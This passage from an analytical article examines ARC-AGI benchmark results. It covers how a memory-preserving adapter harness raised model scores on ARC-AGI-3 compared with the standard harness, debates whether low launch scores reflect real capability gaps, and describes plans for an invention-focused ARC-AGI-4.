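| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(ARC Prize's list doesn't name the harness for Fable's 97.7%, but the standard figure is lower, so it must come from the adapter.)

GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest how much the missing memory lowers its score. In the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium up. I suspect the extra effort in the standard harness mostly goes into working out again what the model already knew, but a stronger model may also write better notes when it thinks for longer.

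ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies because it contains nothing specific to one provider. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without features that were available for Claude. ARC Prize now states in its policy that the two harnesses are meant to answer different questions, and it publishes results from both.

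### A real gap, or an unfamiliar test?

The organisers think each new version exposed something AI systems could not do. Critics can argue that a low first score partly measures how unfamiliar the format is and, for ARC-AGI-3, the effect of a test that made the model forget. The evidence for the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 differs from the evidence for the change from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3.

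The organisers have the better case on the move to ARC-AGI-2. The grids, colours and scoring stayed the same, and no harness was involved, so neither format nor memory can explain why the ARChitects' system fell from 53.5% to 3%. The new tasks were harder in ways that matter. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits.

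For ARC-AGI-3, the scores of under 1% exaggerated the gap between models and people. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to about 99% on the public games without any change to its weights, and people never had to play with their reasoning deleted after each move. The spring evidence about why models failed has the same problem. ARC Prize read 160 records of GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). According to Rodionov's summary of the study, the models often noticed what a single action did without fitting it into a rule for the whole game, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use later. These would be failures of abstraction if the models remembered their earlier reasoning, but the harness had probably deleted it, so they may be failures of memory.

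But memory doesn't fully explain the scores. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. In Rodionov's main experiment, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could keep files and a continuous conversation in every version of the agent. Scores still rose with the stronger model and with more reasoning effort, often by more than they differed between agent versions.

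Results in the standard harness also show a gap closing. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly the same on ARC-AGI-2, at 92.5% and 93.8%, but 7.8% and 81.2% on the games in the standard harness. Fable must be better at something that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure. Part of that advantage may be deciding what to write down, but this is hardly separate from understanding the game, since a player who notes that the second key recolours the far wall has found a rule.

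ARC-AGI-2 scores also predict ARC-AGI-3 scores poorly for models lower on ARC Prize's list, whose skill at the static puzzles has not carried over to the games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The list doesn't include the harness these models used. I expect they would do better with one that suits them, but I would be surprised if it closed the whole gap.

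When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in its scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor. It took five years for a system to pass 80% on ARC-AGI-1, at most eleven months on ARC-AGI-2, and about five months on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter or eight without it. Growing general ability could explain the shorter times on the later versions, but so could developers spending more each year and paying more attention to ARC.

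A low score at launch is weak evidence that success doesn't carry over to a new version, because the foundation looks for tasks that models do badly on. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and people, and that this gap moves by definition, so a version on which models did well from the start would not have been worth releasing.

### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to add

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark targets an "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

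A test of invention would be a bigger change than the earlier ones. A static task has one correct grid and a game has a winning state, so a system can check its own work or at least find out when it has succeeded. A test of invention could remove that check, which would directly test the organisers' view that current reasoning models depend on one. It would also be hard to score, because somebody would have to decide whether an idea is new and whether it is good.

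Models may also have started to close this gap already. The organisers point to recent mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They describe such results as working exhaustively through problems that people have already formalised, using the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3. On that view, a proof of a famous conjecture does not show whether a system can come up with a question or a concept that nobody has given it.
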